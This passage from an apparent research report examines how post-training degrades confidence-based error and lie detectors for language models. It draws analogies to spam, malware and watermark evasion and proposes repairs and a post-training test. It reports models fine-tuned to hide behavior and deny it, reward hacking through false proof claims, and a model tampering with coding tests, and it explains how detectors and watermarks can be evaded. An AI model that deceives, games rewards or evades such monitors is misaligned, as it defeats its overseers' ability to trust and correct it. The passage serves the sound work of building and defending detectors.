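*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives some indirect evidence. The study fine-tuned models to hide a behavior and deny it when asked, without training them against any detector. Detectors fitted separately to each model were worse at catching these lies than lies requested by a prompt. The median AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62 for a classifier that reads output probabilities, and from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for two probes.

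The larger drop for the classifier that reads output probabilities supports the inference only weakly. This classifier uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated follow-up questions rather than the probabilities of the original answer. The classifier and one of the probes also did poorly on some models that had only a prompt telling them to hide the behavior, so fine-tuning may not have caused the classifier's drop.

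Hidden states can also keep information that the output has lost. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), by Bottman and Oblomkov, a model has to decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. It receives a fixed reward for claiming that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. Under some reward settings, the model learned to make this claim on at least 80 percent of the problems where it was false. In the easier version of the task, a probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from the hidden states.

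The model's most probable verdict on those problems was usually wrong, so the output alone would mislead a user. If the false verdicts still had slightly lower probabilities than the true ones, a logit-based detector could have recovered part of the signal. But nobody had trained the model to evade the probe, and a reward that penalized the probe's alarms could have damaged that signal too.

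## What spam, malware and watermark detection show about adaptive opponents

Spam filters and antivirus programs faced adaptive opponents long before detectors for language models existed. Security researchers have worked out how such opponents behave and have measured for years how quickly detectors become less effective. Their results can help predict how training affects a logit-based detector, but only to the extent that training adapts to detectors in the way spammers do.

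### The spam filter and the spammer

Early spam filters were trained on old mail, on the assumption that new mail would look the same. Spammers changed their messages, and the filters began to miss them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game in which the filter labels each message and the spammer may alter a spam message before sending it, with a penalty for each change.

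Let $\Delta U$ be the spammer's gain from getting a blocked message through, and let $W(x,x')$ be the cost of turning message $x$ into $x'$. The spammer finds the cheapest $x'$ that the filter would pass, and sends it only if

$$W(x,x') < \Delta U$$

Otherwise the spammer sends the original unchanged. Altering a message takes effort and can also make it less useful to the spammer. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, a spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

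Suppose the spammer gains 20 from each delivered message and each change costs 1. The operator of the filter loses 1 for each spam message that gets through and 10 for each legitimate message that the filter blocks. Of 100 spam messages, 50 need five changes to pass a lenient filter, 30 need 15 and 20 need 30. Each step up in strictness adds ten to all these numbers, but also blocks some legitimate mail. (The message counts are invented, while the payoffs are among those that Dalvi and colleagues used.)

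| Filter | Changes needed | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked | Operator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5, 15 or 30 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Medium | 15, 25 or 40 | 50 | 2 | 70 |
| Strict | 25, 35 or 50 | 0 | 6 | 60 |

An operator who tests the lenient filter on unaltered mail sees it block all the spam with no false alarms. Once the spammer responds, 80 spam messages get through. An operator who anticipates this chooses the strict filter and loses 60 instead of 80. But if each blocked legitimate message counts as a loss of 100, the strict filter's total loss is 600, and the best choice is to keep the lenient filter and accept the spam.

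Dalvi and colleagues' own filter does more than move a threshold. It treats an innocent-looking message as suspicious if a spammer would have found it worthwhile to turn some spam into that message. If $A(x)$ is what the spammer sends in place of $x$, the filter uses

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could make up to 20 changes. The filter that anticipated the changes missed 93. In another version of the test, where changes had to preserve the message's meaning, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter that anticipated the changes missed 164.

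The improved filter had a large advantage in these tests because it was given the spammer's costs, and the spammer didn't know the filter had adapted. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling, because each time it relearned, the latest disguise stopped working and an older one became useful again.

Dalvi and colleagues also distinguish this game from ordinary drift, in which the data change over time for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Methods for handling drift don't account for changes that depend on the classifier.

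### When the defender moves first

Later researchers often use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes a version in which the defender commits to a classifier, as the operator did in choosing the strict spam filter. The people it will classify then see the classifier and may alter their features at a cost, but they don't if they would gain nothing by it.

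*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) applies the model to decisions such as lending. The lender can see an applicant's credit score but not the applicant's underlying qualification, such as the ability to repay a loan. A score may rise because the applicant has become more likely to repay, or only because the applicant has learned what raises scores.

A model's confidence corresponds to the credit score, and the correctness of its answer corresponds to the hidden qualification. Training that makes more answers correct counts as improvement, and evasion counts as gaming. A lender learns whether a borrower improved or gamed the score when the loan comes due, but a model's operator can tell only by checking answers against labels or some outside source.

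### How malware detectors age

Malware research includes some of the longest measurements of how detectors perform after release. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 for *TESSERACT*, about 10 percent of them malware. Many earlier researchers had mixed apps from all dates at random, so a detector could learn from malware newer than the samples it was tested on.

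Two well-known malware detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when their training and test apps came from the same mix of dates. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the same detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

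They then retrained the detectors every month on newly labelled apps. In every row but the last, they labelled only the apps the detector was least sure about.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | F1, first detector | F1, second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

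For the first detector, labelling about 30 apps a month recovered more than half as much as full retraining did. Labelling a quarter of the apps worked about as well as labelling all of them. But even full retraining didn't bring either detector back to its score on mixed dates.

An operator of a language model might hope for similar results from labelling a few hundred answers. Labelling only the answers that look most doubtful would be risky because it would miss confident errors. To find those, the operator would also need to label some confident answers.

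Pendlebury and colleagues also tried setting aside apps with uncertain classifications for a person to inspect, as an operator would with doubtful answers. This raised the first detector's F1 from 0.58 to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps to inspect. For the second detector, 3,595 apps were set aside, and its F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Its uncertainty was probably no longer a guide to its errors, in which case setting apps aside just removes some that it would have classified correctly.

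More recent work confirms that retraining helps, but only for a time. *Trident* (2026) still describes periodic expert labelling and retraining as the main remedy. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of malware-generated domain names on data from 2017 to 2025. The share of malicious names they missed rose sharply as the training data aged, and yearly retraining gave at best a short-lived improvement. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

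*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) mentions MORPH, a method that reduces the need for human labelling by updating a detector with pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a model rather than a person. As in majority-vote training of a language model, a confident mistake can become the label for the next round.

A detector's performance doesn't always decay quickly. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a year of files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Its AUROC was 0.997 on files from the following 12 weeks. It performed well on new variants of malware families in its training data, and worse on new families.

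### Stale thresholds and lost rankings

F1 depends on the threshold, so a fall in F1 alone doesn't show whether an operator could repair the detector by moving the threshold. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the second detector on data that was half malware instead of one tenth, it flagged more apps, and its F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.53 without any new labels. It missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. Part of its original failure was therefore that it flagged too few apps.

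*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of measure over a much longer period. The researchers used a collection of about a million Android apps, training four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and testing them on apps dating up to 2025. The table gives the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and for a small neural network.

| | 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
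|---|---|---|---|
| Malware missed, LightGBM | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Malware missed, neural network | 2.5% | 52.0% | 64.4% |
| Harmless apps flagged, LightGBM | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Harmless apps flagged, neural network | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| AUROC, LightGBM | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |
| AUROC, neural network | 0.995 | 0.827 | 0.840 |

AUROC fell between the first two periods, and changing the threshold cannot reverse that fall. After that, the detectors missed still more malware and flagged fewer harmless apps, while AUROC rose slightly. This would happen if the scores of all apps drifted down past a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the malware missed in the later period, but it would also flag more harmless apps. These figures are averages over years that differed widely, so the small rise in AUROC may mean nothing, but there is no sign that ranking kept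 getting worse as misses increased.

Haque and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in Android, in developers' habits and in the tactics of malware authors, but their figures can't separate these causes.

Joyce and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of disguise. They collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first, and that at least five unrelated products recognized a month or more later. On these files, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.954. That is still high, but the share of malicious–harmless pairs that the detector ranked in the wrong order rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3 to 4.6 percent.

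That matters because harmless files outnumbered malicious ones in this test by 48 to 1. The area under the precision–recall curve, which takes this imbalance into account, fell from 0.997 to 0.57. Some of that drop comes from the rarity of malicious files, since the main test had equal numbers of both kinds. But rarity can't explain all of it, because the detector scored 0.90 on malware from entirely new families, which was even rarer in its test, at about 1 file in 113. So malware that other products had missed was harder to detect than malware from new families.

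GPT-4.1's rare errors on trivia questions posed the same problem, since even a decent detector would have raised mostly false alarms.

### Can a watermark survive?

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in a model's output to make the output recognizable later. In one common design, a secret key selects some "green" tokens at each position, and the program raises their logits slightly. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. Like a logit-based error detector, this method relies on a pattern in the model's output distribution, but the developer put this pattern there deliberately.

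Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an opponent with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain specified changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The opponent can judge how good any text is as a response to the prompt.
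- The opponent can make random changes that have some minimum chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of such changes leads to an essentially random choice among all the good responses.

The second assumption is about mixing, the process by which a random sequence stops depending on its starting point. After mixing, the text no longer depends on the secret key, so the detector flags it only as often as it flags text that never had a watermark.

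If that false alarm rate is $\epsilon$, the theorem gives the opponent a success probability of about $(1-\epsilon)/2$, with no loss of quality. For a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the success probability is about 45 percent. Under stronger assumptions, it is close to $1-\epsilon$, or 90 percent. The number of changes needed grows with the mixing time, and the theorem doesn't estimate the mixing time for real text.

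The new text must be as good as the original, but it can have a different meaning. For example, a different essay that would earn the same grade is enough. A prompt with only one good response leaves no room for a watermark, because the developer has no choice of responses in which to hide a signal.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on three watermarking methods. To test mixing, the researchers altered texts over up to 1,000 steps and asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts could still be traced to their starting texts. The best automatic judge of quality agreed only moderately with people, with an F1 of 0.77. The alterations removed the watermark 26 percent of the time on average, but only about 10 percent of the time once people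 had checked that the text's quality survived.

These results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that its assumptions can be hard to meet in practice. They may also be out of date, because the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

There are also limits to how well machine-written text can be disguised when it has no watermark. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) finds that text altered to get past detectors still carries traces of its original style, which a different kind of detector can pick up.

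### What more samples can recover

When a detector has only one text to judge, the total variation distance between human and machine writing limits its AUROC. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* answers that detection remains possible with enough texts from the same source, unless the two distributions are identical. If their distance is $\delta$, an AUROC of $a$ takes at most about

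$$n = \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-a}$$

independent texts. With $\delta = 0.1$, no detector can get above about 0.6 from a single text, but about 460 texts are enough for an AUROC of 0.99. Halving the distance to 0.05 raises the number to about 1,840.

The theorem gives a number of this order as the amount required, but sometimes far fewer texts are enough. Suppose a program puts a certain phrase in 10 percent of its texts, people never write that phrase, and the texts are otherwise indistinguishable. The distance is again 0.1, yet 38 texts give an AUROC of 0.99, because a single appearance of the phrase shows that the program wrote them.

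In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged pairs of texts instead of single ones. The theory assumes that someone knows both distributions well enough to build the best possible detector. A second theorem shows that detection may require more texts when they depend on each other, for instance because they share a topic.

More texts aren't always available. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that an investigator can prompt a chatbot repeatedly, but a teacher with one student's essay can't collect more samples of it.

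Detecting errors is more like judging the essay. A bot's posts all come from the same bot, but each of a model's answers is right or wrong on its own, so a thousand answers to other questions don't settle whether this one is true. Many samples can still show whether the model as a whole has changed. An operator who still has the original version could give both versions the same few hundred questions and compare their confidence scores. This would reveal even a modest shift, but not which answers are wrong.

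### What limits a confident wrong answer

Spam still has to sell something and malware still has to run. Disguising them makes them less effective, because the features that reveal them are often the ones that make them useful. Disguising a language model's wrong answer can sacrifice much less, because a logit-based detector reads the probabilities behind the text, and those can change without changing the words the user sees.

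*CORVUS* (2026) reports that fine-tuning open-weight models degraded several fixed hallucination detectors even when the answer text stayed the same. In the spam game's terms, $W(x,x')$ may be close to zero if it counts only changes the reader can see.

A KL penalty can supply part of the missing cost. Suppose a detector flags a question whenever the model's most common answer has a probability below 0.9, and a developer charges the model 0.5 for each flag. The smallest KL divergence that raises an answer from probability $p$ to 0.9 is

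$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{p} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{1-p}$$

Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives the cost of the change, which the model avoids if it exceeds 0.5.

| Probability before training | Cost, $\beta=5$ | Cost, $\beta=1$ | Cost, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 5.73 | 1.15 | 0.11 |

With $\beta=5$, only the answer already near the threshold is worth changing. With $\beta=1$, the middle one is too, and with $\beta=0.1$, all three are. As the penalty weakens, the borderline cases escape detection first, as with spam, and the least confident answers escape last. But a hostile fine-tuner can leave the penalty out.

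A reward for correctness limits confident errors only on questions the model sometimes gets right. On those questions, raising the probability of a wrong answer takes probability away from the right one, which lowers the reward. On a question the model always gets wrong, shifting probability from one wrong answer to another does not change the reward.

Another possible limit is that, to raise confidence only on wrong answers, a model has to respond to something that distinguishes them from right ones, including on questions outside the training set. If it can do that, the distinction exists somewhere inside the model, and a probe might find it. But training can also ruin a ranking without the model making this distinction, by pushing every score to the same extreme, as with the model that answered "1" to every mathematics problem.

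### Pressure without a plan

A spammer intends to get past the filter and can plan several changes ahead. Reinforcement learning only compares outputs that the model happens to produce, so it can be a weaker opponent than the one assumed in the game.

Suppose the detector compares the probability of each sampled answer with the threshold of 0.9, and the model's most likely answer has probability 0.55. Every sampled answer then falls below the threshold and receives the same penalty. GRPO has no difference in penalty to learn from, so this question doesn't push the model to change its probabilities, even if reaching 0.9 would raise the reward. A spammer in this position would make all the necessary changes at once. Training could still raise the answer's probability indirectly, through updates on other questions.

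This protection disappears if the penalty is graded. When a slightly more confident answer gets a slightly higher reward, training can move the model towards the threshold in small steps, without the model planning to get there. The experiments on self-certainty and entropy used graded rewards. Rewarding a detector's raw score during training therefore creates more pressure to evade it than penalising each alarm does, at least on answers far below the threshold.

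Theorists have begun to study opponents that don't calculate their best move. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) discusses agents that learn over repeated rounds and sometimes choose an inferior change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a result that assumes a limit on how far each opponent can move its features, but doesn't assume that opponents are rational. Results like this fit training better than the spam game does, because they depend on how much an opponent can change and not on its goals. However, they concern simple classifiers, and nobody has yet turned them into a guarantee for a detector that reads logits.

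The three sources of optimization pressure therefore resemble different opponents. Ordinary post-training is closest to drift, because the changes don't depend on the detector. Rewarding confidence creates the feedback that Dalvi and colleagues described, but without a spammer's foresight. A hostile fine-tuner has both and is most like a malware author.

The operator of a language model also has the advantage of moving last. Malware writers keep producing new malware after a company updates its detector, so the company has to keep retraining the detector. A language model stops changing when its training ends, so the operator can fit a new detector to the finished model, which will not adapt unless someone trains it again.

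## Repairing or replacing the detector after training

An operator who receives a newly trained model often can't retrain it, but can change how the detector uses the model's probabilities or stop relying on them. The right choice depends on whether training only changed the scale of the confidence scores or also gave right and wrong answers the same scores.

### New thresholds and temperatures

The easiest repair is to set a new threshold. The operator labels a fresh set of answers and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 10 percent of right answers. The new threshold is the confidence value that 10 percent of the labelled right answers fall below. With 200 labelled right answers, the actual false alarm rate will usually be within about four percentage points of the target.

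Temperature scaling changes the probabilities instead. As Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, describe it, the operator divides every logit by the same number $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution. The operator picks the $\tau$ that maximizes the average log-probability of the correct options in a labelled set. If training only doubled the logits, $\tau = 2$ undoes it exactly, and the probability of "Canberra" goes from 0.86 back to 0.60.

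Temperature scaling can fix some ranking errors that a new threshold can't. In an earlier example, sharpening raised the probability of a wrong answer with sixty unlikely alternatives to 0.96, while a right answer had only 0.60. Setting $\tau = 2$ restores their original probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55, which puts the right answer ahead again. But this works only if training sharpened the probabilities equally on every question and the operator can see the probabilities of all the options.

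It can't separate answers whose probabilities have become the same. The formula above is equivalent to

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

so the new probabilities depend only on the old ones, and two questions with the same set of probabilities get the same result at every $\tau$. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right and gives every answer a probability of 0.98. The best $\tau$ is about 4.6, which turns each 0.98 into 0.70. Expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.28 to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5, and the operator still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong.

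*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token from that token's features. These features add information, so the method could in principle improve the ranking too, but the 10 to 50 percent gains the paper reports are in calibration.

### What rescaling achieves on trained models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* repaired most of the RLHF model's miscalibration by adjusting a single temperature. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested a similar repair on nine reasoning models in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They asked each calibration question twice, recorded whether the two answers agreed, and fitted a rising step function that converts average token probability into the expected rate of agreement. This method needs no correctness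 labels.

The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset, covering mathematics and factual questions.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Learned from hidden states and agreement | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Learned from hidden states and correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |

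Recalibration removed about two thirds of the calibration error but did not improve the ranking. The last row shows that these models still had a good deal of information about their errors that average token probability did not capture. However, sampling 100 answers takes a lot of compute, and majority-vote training inflates agreement among them. Zollo and colleagues warn that their learned scores will fail wherever a model repeats the same wrong answer.

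These repairs may not carry over to new kinds of question. When Zollo and colleagues recalibrated token probabilities on one mathematics dataset and tested them on another, average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without recalibration. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that a temperature fitted on one set of factual questions gave an ECE 0.089 higher, on average, when applied to a different set. An operator should therefore fit the repair on questions like those users ask.

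If rescaling isn't enough, a developer can fine-tune the model again. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions paired with their correct answers. Each cell below gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on questions from the same sources, then on a dataset not used in the fine-tuning.

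| Model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better on familiar questions for all four models, and clearly better on the new dataset for two of them. These figures cover only the option each model chose. When Xiao and colleagues measured calibration over all four options, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning on the familiar questions for every model. They did not measure ranking, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the operator has to retest the detector afterwards.

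### Letting another model score the answer

Another approach is to have a separate model read the answer and to base detection on that model's probabilities. *CORVUS* reported that fine-tuning could degrade detectors without changing the answer text, but a separate model will give the same text the same score as before.

The base model from before post-training is the obvious replacement detector, since base models tend to be better calibrated. Tan, Yang and colleagues fed each trained model's short factual answer to its base model and averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, this reduced expected calibration error from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.21 to 0.03 for an Olmo2-7B model whose training had ended with RLVR. They got nearly the same benefit by training a linear map from the trained model's final hidden states to the base model's, so the trained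 model's hidden states still contained much of the information needed for calibration.

Luo and colleagues use the base model only to choose a temperature, without any labels. They match the trained model's probabilities to the base model's, but only on questions where both prefer the same option. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, while the trained model gives A 0.97 and the others 0.01. A perfect match would lower A to 0.1, but temperature scaling always leaves A at least level with the rest. The closest it can get is 0.25 for every option, which takes an infinite temperature. (They state that this happens whenever the base model gives the trained model's choice less than an equal share. That is too broad, because a finite temperature can fit better if the base model's favourite is the trained model's close second.)

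Leaving out the disagreements reduced Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's ECE on the MMLU exam from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 from a temperature fitted with labels. *DiCal* (2026) reports improving on this method for Llama-3.1-8B, reducing ECE from 0.078 to 0.029.

Base models do much worse on long reasoning. When Zollo and colleagues had base models score the full responses of five Qwen3 reasoning models, average AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Scoring only the final answer gave 0.46 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. They attribute the poor results to long chains of reasoning being too unlike the base model's training text. Length may also contribute, if hard problems lead to long responses full of predictable text.

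A model from another family can catch errors that the original makes confidently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure a second model's perplexity on the answer in a single pass. On MMLU, this perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own token entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B, the gap was wider, at 0.90 against 0.50. It was small on school mathematics, at 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia without a supporting passage, the answering model's own entropy did better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

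The method fails when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions with supporting passages, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. The checking model was at least as accurate as the answering model in every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, so their results give little evidence about checking the most capable models, for which an operator may have no equally accurate checker.

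Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare only the text of the answers. They measure how similar a model's answers are to each other and subtract their average similarity to other models' answers. Suppose a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to other models' answers. Self-consistency alone would suggest an uncertainty of 0.05, but the gap of 0.55 shows that other models disagree. Among the 5 percent of answers with the highest self-consistency, wrong answers had significantly larger gaps than right ones. Adding the gap to the uncertainty from self-consistency also ranked answers better than self-consistency alone did for the same number of samples. The gap was most useful for questions with one right answer.

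A slightly altered copy of the same model is much less useful. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of a small model stored at different numerical precisions. The more precise copy's entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68, and adding the disagreement between the copies improved detection only a little. When the second copy used three bits per parameter, the AUROC of a disagreement score fell to 0.41, because the badly degraded copy disagreed most with confident answers.

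An operator without a second model can ask the original model whether its answer is correct. Models are more confident in answers that appear as their own, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest pasting the answer into the user's message before asking. On MMLU, this lowered expected calibration error by an average of 0.10 when they read the probability of "true", and by 0.18 when the model stated a percentage. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2.

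The gains in ECE partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They asked about all four options for each question, three of which are always wrong, so almost any general reduction in confidence would improve ECE. Models remained overconfident even with the remedy. Their average confidence across the four options added up to between 135 and 243 percent, depending on how the researchers asked.

All these scorers are safer to use as checks than as training rewards. When a model trained against Intuitor's frozen scorer, its answers got worse while their scores rose. An operator who wants an independent check has to keep at least one scorer out of training.

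### Checks against documents and code

Retrieved documents and executed code provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's confidence. If a program returns 12 where the specification requires 15, it has failed, whether the model gave its tokens a probability of 0.5 or 0.999. A retrieved record can contradict a false birthday even if the model repeats that birthday in every sample.

These checks can also fail. Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include, and in Wong and colleagues' coding task the model learned to interfere with the tests, so the operator should run hidden tests where the model can't edit them. Retrieval works only if a reliable document covers the claim, and failing to find one doesn't make the claim false. Another language model often has to judge whether the document supports the claim, and the model being trained can learn to exploit that judge's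 mistakes too. Web search can still provide a useful outside signal, as it did for the labels used to train the probes in *Features as Rewards*.

Checking every answer this way may cost too much. An operator who checks mainly the doubtful answers should also check a random sample of the answers that raised no alarm. If 3 percent of the answers that raised no alarm are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about six errors on average, and the chance of finding none is only 0.2 percent. If 300 random checks find no errors, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate among these answers is below 1 percent.

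### Access to token probabilities

An operator can run any of these methods on an open-weight model, but access to a commercial model's probabilities depends on the provider and can change between versions. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 through their online interfaces in 2025. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported results for GPT-5.2 with a method that reads the probability of "true". But Goloburda and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 exposed no token probabilities, so a detector built for an earlier OpenAI model may stop working after an upgrade.

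Partial access to output probabilities limits the choice of detector. If a provider returns probabilities only for the chosen token and a few alternatives, the operator can compute perplexity exactly but can only approximate token entropy. The operator cannot compute self-certainty, which also requires the probabilities of the unlikely tokens.

An operator without access to the answering model's probabilities or hidden states can use a second model's perplexity, which requires only the second model's probabilities. Zollo and colleagues also trained a confidence score on another model's internal representation of the question and response. It had an AUROC of 0.705, almost the same as the 0.708 they got using the answering model's hidden states.

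Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler but less dependable. In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* found that stated confidence, combined with temperature scaling, often had less than half the calibration error of token probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. In Zollo and colleagues' tests of newer reasoning models, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for token probabilities.

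### A test to run after each training run

To find out which repair a model needs, the operator should compare it with the checkpoint from before training. The test needs labels but no new training:

1. Collect about 1,000 fresh questions that resemble real use and that no training run has included.
2. Sample ten answers to each question from both checkpoints, and label them right, wrong or abstaining.
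3. Apply the old threshold to both checkpoints. Then fit a new one on half the questions and test it on the other half.
4. Compute AUROC across questions, using one answer to each, and within questions that have both right and wrong answers at both checkpoints.
5. Repeat the measurements with a detector that nobody has used in training, such as a second model's perplexity.

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the number of questions. When the AUROC is near 0.78, 200 wrong answers among 1,000 give a margin of error of about 0.04. With 40 among 200, the margin is about 0.09, which is too wide to detect a moderate decline.

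A fall in AUROC can also mean that training fixed the errors that were easy to detect and left the hard ones. To check for this, the operator can recompute AUROC on only the questions that both checkpoints got right or both got wrong. If it falls there too, the model's confidence has become less informative about which of those questions it gets right. The table assumes that the operator has made this check.

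| Result compared with the earlier checkpoint | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms and errors fall together, and AUROC holds | The model has improved | Keep the detector and refit the threshold if needed |
| The old threshold misses more errors, but a new one catches as many as before | Confidence has risen without changing the ranking much | Refit the threshold or temperature |
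| AUROC falls within questions but holds across them | Confidence still reflects difficulty, but is worse at comparing answers to one question | Keep flagging doubtful answers, but don't use confidence to choose among samples |
| AUROC falls across questions, but the unused detector still works | The output probabilities have lost information that is available elsewhere | Replace the detector |
| AUROC falls across questions for both detectors | The errors have become harder to detect in general | Rely on outside checks, or return to the earlier checkpoint |

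Wang and colleagues' results would lead an operator to expect the third pattern after GRPO, although they measured only the decline within questions. The last pattern doesn't prove that the new model has learned to evade both detectors, because its wrong answers may simply look more plausible to every reader, including the second model.

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from an unknown source may have no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. They can still measure the AUROC of its confidence on fresh questions to decide whether that confidence is useful. But if the AUROC is low, they can't tell whether the fine-tuning damaged the signal or the model never had a good one.
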